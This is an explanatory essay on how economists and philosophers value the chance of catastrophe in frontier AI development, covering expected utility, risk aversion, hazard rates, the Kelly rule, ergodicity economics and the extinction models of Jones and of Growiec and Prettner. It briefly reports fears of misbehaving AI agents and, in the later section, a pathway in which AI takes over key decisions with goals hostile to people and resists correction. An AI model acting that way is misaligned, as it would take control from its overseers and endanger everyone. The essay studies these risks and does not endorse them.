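# Risk preferences and nonlinear payoffs in decisions to develop frontier AI

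## How a gamble with catastrophe is valued

Frontier AI development means building AI systems more capable than any existing ones. A small number of companies do most of it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. More capable systems could bring much faster economic growth and better medicine, but they could also cause an irreversible catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Economists and philosophers have methods for weighing a likely gain against a less likely disaster, and some have recently applied them to AI. Their answers vary enormously, mostly because of a few easily missed assumptions about value.

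AI developers now discuss the danger openly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He called for a slower pace and warned that a more capable group of misbehaving AI agents could do catastrophic damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both said they agreed, according to Das (2026) in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, as saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

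### The decision

Suppose a developer, or a whole society, can take one step up in AI capability. The step brings a gain with probability 1 − p and ruin with probability p, where ruin means an outcome after which no further choices or gains are possible. Declining the step leaves things as they are. A decision-maker's risk cutoff is the highest p at which they would still take the step.

The standard way to find it is expected utility theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability:

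EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Taking the step is therefore worth (1 − p) × U(with AI) + p × U(ruin), and declining is worth U(without AI). If ruin counts as 0, its term drops out, and the two options tie when (1 − p) × U(with AI) = U(without AI). Solving for p gives the cutoff:

p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Jones (2023) uses this rule in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economic study of AI-driven growth and extinction risk. The example below uses figures from that study.

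Utility has no natural unit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains, adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, leaves all the rankings unchanged, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit rank temperatures alike. Utilities represent willingness to gamble. If someone would take the step at a 9% risk of ruin but refuse it at 11%, their utility for today's world is about nine tenths of the way from ruin to the gain. The cutoff and the utilities therefore express the same preference, and people with settled views about risking human extinction would not need to calculate one from the other. Few people have such views, so economists infer the shape of utility from smaller choices, about wages or everyday dangers, and extend it to extinction. Every figure in this section depends on that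 large extrapolation.

The word "independence" has two unrelated meanings here. Two events are statistically independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Enrichment and catastrophe from AI may well not be independent in this sense, since the AI that could enrich people most may also be the most dangerous. The independence axiom concerns preferences, and says that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still do so after the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion. Expected utility theory requires this, but many people's choices violate it.

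### Curvature

Most people would rather have a secure salary than a coin flip between double the salary and nothing. Expected utility theory explains this preference with concave utility, meaning that each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. A person with concave utility for money prefers a sure sum to any gamble that pays the same sum on average. Critics reply that people can dislike risk for other reasons, but within expected utility theory, risk aversion is equivalent to concave utility.

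The usual family of concave functions is CRRA, short for constant relative risk aversion. A single number, γ (gamma), sets the curvature. With c for consumption, ū for a constant and log for the natural logarithm:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

Setting γ = 0 gives a straight line. Suppose a coin flip permanently doubles your consumption on heads and halves it on tails. The average result is 1.25 times your current consumption, and someone with γ = 0 would value the flip at that amount. Someone with γ = 1 would value it at 1.0 and wouldn't care whether it happened. Someone with γ = 2 would value it at only 0.8 and would give up a fifth of their consumption to avoid it. "Relative" means that these proportions are the same for rich and poor people.

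### Why death needs a number

The constant ū made no difference to the coin flip, because the person is alive in every outcome and ū is added to each. It matters a great deal when one of the outcomes is death. Suppose γ = 2 and the constant is left out, so that u = −1/c. Today's life, with c = 1, has a utility of −1, and a life a hundred times richer has a utility of −0.01. If death has a utility of 0, it is better than both, and the best policy is to end the world as soon as possible. Treating death as zero consumption doesn't solve the problem, because its utility is then minus infinity for any γ of 1 or more. No gain would justify even the slightest risk of death, yet people accept a small risk of death when they drive to a shop.

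Evidence is still needed on how much people value life over death. The usual source is the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Many readers misunderstand the name. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, stresses that it estimates what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying and does not put a dollar value on individual lives. In the US Coast Guard's example, if people accept $132 to face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $132 × 100,000, or $13.2 million. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

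Jones works from a rounder $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in Jones's calculation is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. (The official dollar figure has gone up since, but the Department raises it in line with prices and real incomes, so the ratio should move much less.) In symbols, the value of a year of life relative to consumption is

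v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Call today's consumption 1. At that point u′ equals 1 for every γ in the family, and v is simply u(1). Setting it to 6 fixes the constant. In the log case ū = 6. With γ = 2 it has to be 7, because 7 − 1/1 = 6. Plain linear utility, u = c, has no constant, and it makes a year of life worth just one year's consumption, which is far below what people's behaviour suggests.

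The amount people pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk is weak evidence of their attitude to a 1-in-10 risk, and even weaker evidence of their attitude to a risk that everyone dies at once. Still, it rules out the absurd results above.

### A worked example

Suppose the step, if it goes well, permanently doubles everyone's consumption. With linear utility, today scores 1 and the good outcome scores 2, so the cutoff is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. With log utility, today scores 6 and the good outcome scores 6 + log 2 = 6.69, so the cutoff is 1 − 6/6.69, or about 10%. With γ = 2, the good outcome scores 7 − 1/2 = 6.5, so the cutoff is 1 − 6/6.5, or about 8%.

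A much larger prize would be a 55-fold rise, which 40 years of growth at 10% a year would produce. That is close to the gap Jones cites between living standards in the United States and in the least developed countries.

| Utility function | Score today | Score at 2 times | Cutoff | Score at 55 times | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = c (linear) | 1 | 2 | 50% | 55 | 98% |
| u = 6 + log c (γ = 1) | 6 | 6.69 | 10% | 10.01 | 40% |
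| u = 7 − 1/c (γ = 2) | 6 | 6.5 | 8% | 6.98 | 14% |

Curvature explains only part of the spread, because the linear row also puts a much lower value on life. If linear utility is given the same starting point as the other two rows, with u = 5 + c, the cutoff for a doubling falls from 50% to 14%, not far from the log figure, but the cutoff for the 55-fold rise is still 90%. Most of the caution therefore comes from how much people value being alive when the gain is modest, and from curvature when the gain is enormous.

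If the same people would enjoy the gain and suffer the catastrophe, the size of the population doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. The number of future years also cancels if it is the same on both sides. These factors no longer cancel when a company's owners collect most of the gain and everyone else shares the danger, or when the gain includes longer lives as well as richer ones.

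### Ceilings on utility

The log and γ = 2 cases diverge as the prize keeps growing. Log utility has no upper limit, so for any risk short of certainty, some prize is large enough to justify it. But log utility rises so slowly that a 50% cutoff requires a 403-fold rise in consumption, and a 90% cutoff requires consumption to rise by a factor of about 3 × 10²³. With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption therefore gives a cutoff of 1 − 6/7, or 14.3%, barely above the 14.1% for the 55-fold rise. Economists call utility with such a ceiling bounded, and CRRA utility is bounded whenever γ is greater than 1.

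The St. Petersburg game provides one argument for a ceiling on utility. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on flip n. The average prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, which is infinite because every term equals 1, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Log utility for money solves this version, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the puzzle returns if the prizes are in units of utility, and that bounding the utility function is one way to eliminate it. The drawback is that near the ceiling, further gains add almost no utility. With γ = 2, going from a 55-fold gain to limitless wealth justifies only about a fifth of a percentage point of extra risk, and readers who find that too cautious have a reason to doubt the ceiling.

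In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) took the standpoint of a planner acting for all of humanity and compared economic futures ranging from abundance to extinction. Under what they regard as realistic risk aversion, the planner pays heavily to reduce the risk of extinction, and may prefer not to develop transformative AI if some of that risk remains. They found that only unbounded utility could overturn this result, and that even then the planner would pay a large amount for safety.

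### From hazard rates to probabilities

So far p has been a single number, as if the danger came and went in a moment. In practice it may build up over months or years, and researchers describe it with a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. Probabilities do not, because a catastrophe can only strike a world that has survived so far. To convert one into the other, cut the period into many short intervals. The chance of surviving each interval is 1 minus its small hazard, and multiplying all those chances together gives e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. The probability of catastrophe is the remainder:

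P = 1 − e^(−H)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year, the cumulative hazard, H, is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe, P, is about 11%. H and P are nearly equal when they are small, but the gap between them widens as the risk grows. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of log 4, or about 1.386.

The same formula converts a risk cutoff into a maximum length of exposure. A society with log utility that stands to double its consumption has a cutoff of about 10%, which equals a cumulative hazard of 0.11. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, it could accept about eleven months of exposure, or eight months if γ = 2.

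Whether going slower uses up more of that budget depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard builds up with time spent at a capability level. An asteroid strike is the classic case outside AI. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen. Step hazard comes with each advance to a new level. For AI, a model already in use creates state hazard every month it runs, while training a stronger model with unknown properties creates step hazard however long training takes.

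An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of hazard. State hazard is 0.01 a month, and the whole climb to some higher capability carries a step hazard of 0.2. Over 18 months, H is 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38, a 32% chance of catastrophe. Stretching the same climb over 36 months raises H to 0.56 and the risk to 43%. Delay alone therefore increases the risk, so the case for it depends on how people use the time. In Gan's model, safety research accumulates knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard. If delay gave researchers time to halve all the hazards before the 36-month climb began, H would fall to 0.28 and the risk to 24%, leaving aside any danger during the research itself.

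## Counting outcomes linearly, and why repeated gambles end in ruin

Curved utility for consumption describes how much a person gains from getting richer, but it doesn't tell us how to value additional people. Suppose a rescue team can save ten people for certain, or take an even chance of saving nine or eleven. A risk-averse team prefers the certain ten, which means it counts the eleventh person for less than the tenth. An impartial decision-maker seems to have no reason to do this, because the thousandth good life is worth as much to the person living it as the first was to someone else. On this view, value rises linearly with the number of good lives, and the right choice is the one with the highest expected total. Economists call this attitude risk neutrality.

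Risk neutrality also saves more people when there are many separate choices to make. In a thousand rescues, each offering a choice between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving thirty or none, a cautious team saves 10,000 people. A risk-neutral team saves about 15,000 and would need extraordinarily bad luck to save fewer than 10,000.

Total utility can be linear in the number of people however sharply each person's utility curves in consumption. In the earlier example with γ = 2, doubling everyone's consumption justified an 8% risk of ruin. Doubling the number of people instead, with each as well off as people are today, doubles total utility and justifies a 50% risk. That figure is the same for every γ, because total utility keeps growing with the number of people even when each person's utility is bounded.

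### When linear counting favours delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) applies this way of counting to space settlement, estimating how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. The argument assumes that value is "aggregative", meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy. It also assumes that welfare does not count for less merely because it lies in the future. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. With only biological humans, ten billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

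Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up very little of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Suppose the settled future would last T years and produce value at a steady rate. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of that value, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a fraction 0.01 in expectation. The two are equal when d = 0.01 × T, which is 10 million years if T is a billion. This is why Bostrom says that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in 100 million.

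The calculation assumes that the delay really does lower the risk overall, after adding any state hazard that builds up in the meantime. It also gives full weight to people who do not yet exist. Bostrom contrasted it with a "person-affecting" view, concerned mainly with people alive now and those who will exist anyway, on which speed matters much more because people may die of old age before the benefits arrive. (Bostrom returned to the interests of people now alive in a 2026 paper on AI.)

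### Double or nothing with the world

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried said yes, very strongly. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

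The average result of one round is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 Earths, so a linear decision-maker plays. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ Earths with probability 0.51ⁿ and none otherwise, so the average is 1.02ⁿ Earths.

| Rounds | Earths if every round succeeds | Chance that anything is left | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
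| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 1 in 420 trillion | 2.69 |

For a player who counts outcomes linearly, each extra round improves the plan on average. Stopping after eleven rounds is better than stopping after ten, and stopping after twelve is better still, so the player never has a reason to stop. But never stopping leads to ruin with probability 1, which makes it the worst plan available.

Cowen asked whether this wouldn't just "St. Petersburg paradox" Bankman-Fried into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." The arithmetic is correct, since the 0.12% of cases that end with 1,024 Earths keep the average high, but most people still find the policy appalling.

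Better odds delay ruin but don't prevent it for someone who keeps playing. If each doubling of consumption carried a 9% risk of ruin, someone with the log utility that Jones uses would accept two doublings and then refuse, because each further doubling adds the same amount of utility while there is more and more to lose. The linear player, offered doublings of the number of Earths at the same risk, would keep going, and after 50 rounds the chance that anything remained would be below 1%. AI developers also face a series of choices, since after each successful model they decide whether to build the next one.

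Bostrom's argument for patience and Bankman-Fried's willingness to gamble measure value on the same linear scale, but they differ in what a win adds. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths were in universes that could not interact, because otherwise people from the first might eventually have colonised the second, and the copy would not have doubled the total value. For AI, if refusing a dangerous step only delays the gains by ten years, and the step would be safe by then, a linear decision-maker should wait to avoid any risk above about one in 100 million, but should accept almost any risk if refusing means permanently losing an astronomically large future. Under linear counting, whether the gains would still be available later may matter more than whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%.

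### The Kelly rule

Gamblers have a good answer to the same problem with money, which is to bet only part of it. John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out how much in 1956. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* sets out the simplest case. A gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth on a coin that wins with probability p. Their wealth is multiplied by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so the expected growth in the logarithm of wealth per round is

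g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Under the Kelly rule, the gambler chooses the f that makes this as large as possible, which is f = 2p − 1. With a 51% coin, the stake is 2% of current wealth. Wealth then grows by about 0.02% a round and takes roughly 3,500 rounds to double. Larger stakes slow this growth, and above about 4% wealth shrinks in the long run even though every bet is favourable. With f = 1, a single loss takes everything.

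Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule can still lose most of their money. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who each started with 1,000 units and made 700 bets, with a 14% advantage every time. Under the Kelly rule, 166 of them finished with more than a hundred times their starting wealth, but the unluckiest finished with 18 units. At half the Kelly stake, the worst result was 145 units, and only one gambler finished with more than a hundred times their starting wealth. The gambler left with 18 units could still keep betting, and Ziemba points out that someone who follows the Kelly rule without borrowing cannot go bankrupt as long as their capital is infinitely divisible.

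A gambler who stakes 2% of their money and loses still has 98% to rebuild with. Humanity cannot stake only part of its survival, so even a 2% chance of extinction puts everything at risk, and extinction would leave nothing to rebuild with. Splitting one large step into many small ones does not help by itself, because each small step still puts the whole world at stake, though at better odds. People may, however, learn something useful between steps.

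If the only choices are to bet nothing (f = 0) or everything (f = 1), the Kelly rule excludes every gamble with any chance of ruin, because g(1) is minus infinity for any p below 1. It would exclude even a cure for every disease if the cure carried a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. Log utility has the same flaw when death is treated as zero consumption. The Kelly rule is therefore excellent for choosing how much to bet, but not useful for deciding whether to take an all-or-nothing gamble.

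### Averages over time and averages over worlds

The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists went wrong when they began averaging across possible outcomes. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he considers a coin toss that raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average result is a 5% gain per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss. If you start with $100 and toss 100 times, the average over all possible players is about $13,000, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents.

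The first figure is an ensemble average, which is the average across many parallel players. The second reflects a time average, which follows one player through many rounds. Peters calls a quantity ergodic if the two averages are equal, and wealth usually isn't ergodic. In the coin game, a few extremely lucky players pull up the ensemble average, but nobody else can share their winnings. Peters writes that an ordinary expected value averages over "an ensemble of copies of myself that cannot be accessed".

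Peters and colleagues propose that people should instead maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time, an approach called ergodicity economics. Maximising growth gives the same choices as linear utility when each bet adds or subtracts a fixed sum, and the same choices as log utility when each bet multiplies wealth. This fits the examples above rather well. The thousand rescues add up, so good and bad luck average out and risk neutrality works. The doublings of the Earth multiply, so a single loss multiplies everything by zero and ends the series.

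Peters's theory has some experimental support. A Copenhagen group gave the same people about $150 in each of two settings, one with additive gambles and one with multiplicative gambles, and had them make 312 choices in each. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that their risk preferences were roughly linear in the additive setting and roughly logarithmic in the multiplicative one, as the theory predicts. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) criticises Peters's account, and economists still dispute both the theory and the interpretation of the experiment.

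Even if people do behave this way, it is doubtful that the theory can contribute much to a decision about extinction. A bet that risks everything has a time-average growth rate of minus infinity, so the theory, like the Kelly rule, rejects every such bet. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, acknowledge that they did not develop their methods for a bet on a coin toss after which the player drops dead. A step in AI that might end human history is close to that case, because a loss would leave no long run to average over.

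### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, Paul Samuelson (1971) accepted that someone who maximises the long-run growth of their wealth is virtually certain to finish richer than someone following a different rule, if the sequence of gambles is long enough. But he denied that maximising growth is therefore the rational choice, because people also care how much they win or lose, and different people weigh those amounts differently.

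Ten rounds of the 51% coin illustrate Samuelson's point. Suppose one gambler stakes 2% of their wealth each time and another stakes everything. The careful gambler has a 99.88% chance of finishing with more money than the other, but averages only 1.004 times the starting sum, compared with 1.22 times for the reckless one. Someone who values money linearly should prefer to stake everything, and already knows that they will almost certainly lose. Samuelson showed that for every utility function in the power family except the log, the growth rule is worse than the best strategy, however many rounds are played.

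Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the growth rule with expected utility theory for an investor who divides their money between stocks and a safe asset. The fraction of wealth that expected utility theory recommends putting in stocks is the growth rule's fraction divided by γ, the investor's relative risk aversion, so the two agree only when γ = 1. Toda's title is harsher than this result requires, but the result is hard to dispute. Even Ziemba, who defends the Kelly rule for investors, concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct.

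An older argument by Samuelson applies more directly to Cowen's game. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes offering a colleague a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused one flip but said he would accept a hundred, expecting the law of averages to protect him. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach must also refuse the whole series. The result depends on that condition about wealth, and Ross (1999) showed that accepting long sequences of good bets is often consistent with expected utility theory.

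The proof also works in reverse. Someone who accepts each round of double or nothing, however many Earths there already are, must accept any fixed number of rounds. The near-certain ruin after ten rounds is therefore not a separate objection to linear value. Anyone horrified by it must reject one of two premises already used in the first round, either that two Earths are twice as good as one or that averages should decide. Samuelson's argument gives the linear player no reason to reject either premise. It shows only that the mathematics of growth doesn't settle the choice between linear and log utility, so a case for log utility needs another basis, such as the diminishing returns people get from consumption.

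### Fanaticism

Ten rounds of Cowen's game amount to a single gamble with a 0.12% chance of an enormous prize. Philosophers use the terms "fanaticism" and "recklessness" for letting a large enough prize outweigh any odds against winning it, as unbounded utility does. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give the example of a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

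Refusing one of the trades means that some slight loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call that timidity. Accepting them all is reckless. They prove that every theory of how to value gambles must be timid, be reckless, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Whether expected utility theory is timid or reckless depends on whether utility has an upper limit.

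With Bostrom's numbers, counting outcomes linearly could justify extreme risks in AI development. Suppose a linear decision-maker believed that refusing a dangerous step would leave a world of ten billion people per century, that success would allow 10³⁸ people per century, and that both futures would last equally long. They should take the step if its chance of success is better than one in 10²⁸. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the fate of everyone alive would depend on a guess.

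A reckless decision-maker also faces more abstract problems. They prefer the St. Petersburg game, whose average payoff is infinite, to any prize it can actually pay, so whatever they won, they would want to swap it for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak assumptions, such a person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good for certain. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that this kind of reasoning becomes "really wacky and weird" when it involves infinity.

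The simple remedy of ignoring very small probabilities could mean ignoring every outcome, because any outcome is improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but the choice still depends on long shots just above the threshold. Precautionary rules that give more weight to bad outcomes are not enough on their own either. In the best-known theory of that kind, a large enough prize still justifies the gamble unless utility has a ceiling.

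A ceiling on total value does stop the devil's trades, but it creates other problems. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin flip in which tails brings an hour of misery and heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life. If those years already come close enough to the ceiling, it would be wrong to accept one more second of misery on tails in return for 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads. A ceiling can also favor gambles on very unlikely possibilities. In a utopia with a well-documented happy past, total value is already near its maximum, so a modest benefit to everybody alive would add almost nothing. It could be better to help just a few people, and only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true, because only then would there be much room for improvement.

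The strangest drawback of a ceiling on total value arises if good lives anywhere count towards the total. The value of helping the world's poorest people then depends on how well things went long ago in remote galaxies that nobody can reach. The value of human survival would too. If the universe were already full of flourishing civilisations, a decision-maker with such a ceiling would see human extinction as a small loss, so the acceptable risk from AI would depend partly on how much life flourishes elsewhere.

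## Diminishing returns to wealth: why growth buys little extinction risk

A ceiling on how much one person can gain from getting richer is much easier to believe than a ceiling on total value, which has strange consequences. Jones uses this idea to argue for caution about AI. In Jones's models, a planner acting for everyone weighs faster growth against extinction, and how much risk the planner accepts depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

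### How long to run the AI

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society switches on an advanced AI and chooses how many years, T, to leave it running. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and the hazard of extinction is δ (delta) a year. Consumption therefore rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. With death at zero, the planner picks the T that maximises

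EU = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Suppose the planner considers one more year. It raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × u′(c) × c to utility. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, an expected loss of δ × u(c). The planner should carry on while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

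The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and it starts at 6. The right side compares the growth and the danger that AI brings.

Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and tries hazards of 1% and 2%, describing them as "completely made up". At 1%, another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing a life in which each year is worth six times consumption. The expected loss is 6%, less than the gain, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, further growth matters less to them and they have more to lose. The planner stops using AI once a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

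How long v takes to reach 10 depends on the curvature of the utility function. With log utility, v = 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which requires consumption to rise 55-fold. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, so consumption has to rise by only 57%.

| γ | Years of AI at δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction | Years of AI at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
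| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

At a hazard of 2%, the expected loss from an extra year is 12% and the gain is 10%, so the planner never starts. The curvature γ doesn't affect whether to start, because life has the same value today in every version of the model. The AI stays off if the annual hazard is more than a sixth of the annual growth rate, or 1.67% in this example. Just below that threshold, at a hazard of 1.5%, the log planner runs the AI for about seven years instead of 40.

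The log planner would accept up to a 40% risk for a 55-fold rise if the only alternative were no rise. But here the planner can stop at any point, and stops at 33% because another year of growth wouldn't justify the added risk.

Jones's hazard rates are invented, so it is useful to know what holds for any growth rate g and hazard rate δ. With γ = 2, the planner never accepts a total risk above about 5.4%, however fast the growth or small the hazard. With log utility, the limit is 63%, and the planner takes more total risk as the hazard falls. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, this planner would run the AI for 140 years, making everyone more than a million times richer at a 50% risk of extinction. It is hard to believe that anyone would value the last few doublings enough to keep taking the risk.

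### Why infinite wealth hardly helps

Jones's second model is closer to a real decision about deployment. Society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. Mortality from other causes stays at 1% a year, and the planner discounts future utility by 2% a year to account for impatience, births and deaths.

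| γ | Risk cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Risk cutoff if AI brings infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The γ = 2 row is easy to reproduce. Utility starts at 6 and can never exceed 7. Discounted utility summed over all future years is 325 without AI, about 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. The cutoff for infinite consumption is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. It is this low because utility starts at six sevenths of its maximum, so unlimited wealth can add only the last seventh. After discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that seventh, so AI can add at most a fourteenth of the maximum.

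A ceiling on utility produces this caution only if people are already near it. With γ = 1.01, the ceiling is 106 and people today are at 6, so infinite consumption would justify a 93% risk of extinction. At γ = 1, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

Concern for future generations does not by itself settle how cautious to be, because it can lower or raise the cutoff depending on the utility function. With γ = 2, when Jones cuts the combined discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. Later generations would get close to the utility ceiling through ordinary growth, so AI would bring them little while still putting their existence at risk. With log utility and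 10% growth, the same change raises the cutoff from 36% to 60%, because utility has no ceiling and faster growth keeps adding to it forever.

### The log planner and the log gambler

Jones's log planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, which seems to contradict the Kelly rule. That rule also relies on log utility but rejects any chance of losing everything.

The gambler and the planner differ because the gambler gives the worst outcome a utility of minus infinity, while Jones's planner gives death a utility of 0. The planner gives life a utility of 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. This also reaches 0 when log c = −6, which means consumption is 1/403 of today's level, or about $100 a year. The planner therefore treats extinction as no worse than everyone living on $100 a year forever. A Kelly gambler would also take the planner's bet if the loss were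 that size, with a two-thirds chance of multiplying their wealth by 55 and a one-third chance of dividing it by 403.

The $100 comes from the estimate that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. If death were instead as bad as living on $1 a year, a year of life would be worth 10.6 years' consumption, and the planner would never switch on the AI even at a hazard of 1%. As the consumption level equivalent to death falls towards zero, the value of life grows without limit and the planner refuses every risk, just as the gambler does.

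With γ = 2, the formula implies that anyone living on less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead. Hundreds of millions of people live on less, and they clearly don't think so. The γ = 2 curve may describe fairly well what Americans would gain from getting richer, but it gives absurd results for poor people.

The log curve does better here. Living standards in the least developed countries are about a fiftieth of the American level, and at that income the log formula values a year of life at roughly two years' consumption, compared with six for the average American. People there would accept a hazard of nearly 5% a year in return for 10% growth, about three times what the average American would accept. Jones also concludes, in general terms, that poorer people would be more willing to gamble their lives on much higher living standards. A planner who uses the American value of life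 is therefore more cautious than many of the world's people might want.

### Catastrophes that come later

Jones's second model has a single moment of danger. Growiec and Prettner also considered catastrophes that happen long after the AI arrives. They analyze transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. They divide the path to extinction into four questions: whether such AI arrives, whether it takes over the most important decisions, whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and, if they don't, whether it is corrigible, meaning that it can correct its goals when circumstances change. If each answer has a 50% probability, the chance of extinction is 19%.

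They describe several ways things could go wrong. The AI might not care about people, or its goals might leave out something people need, such as fresh water. It might pursue something that turns out to be lethal. The side effects of rapid growth might build up unnoticed, or the AI might stop working after people depend on it. In the good case, which they call cornucopia, the AI stays safe and the economy grows at the pace of computing hardware.

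Growiec and Prettner tried values of γ from 0.7 to 2, discount rates from 0.2% to 5%, and growth after an AI takeover of 5% to 40% a year, compared with 1.75% without one. In their preferred case (γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth), the planner should develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, the planner should go ahead only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the extinction hazard keeps rising as people get richer, the planner essentially never goes ahead.

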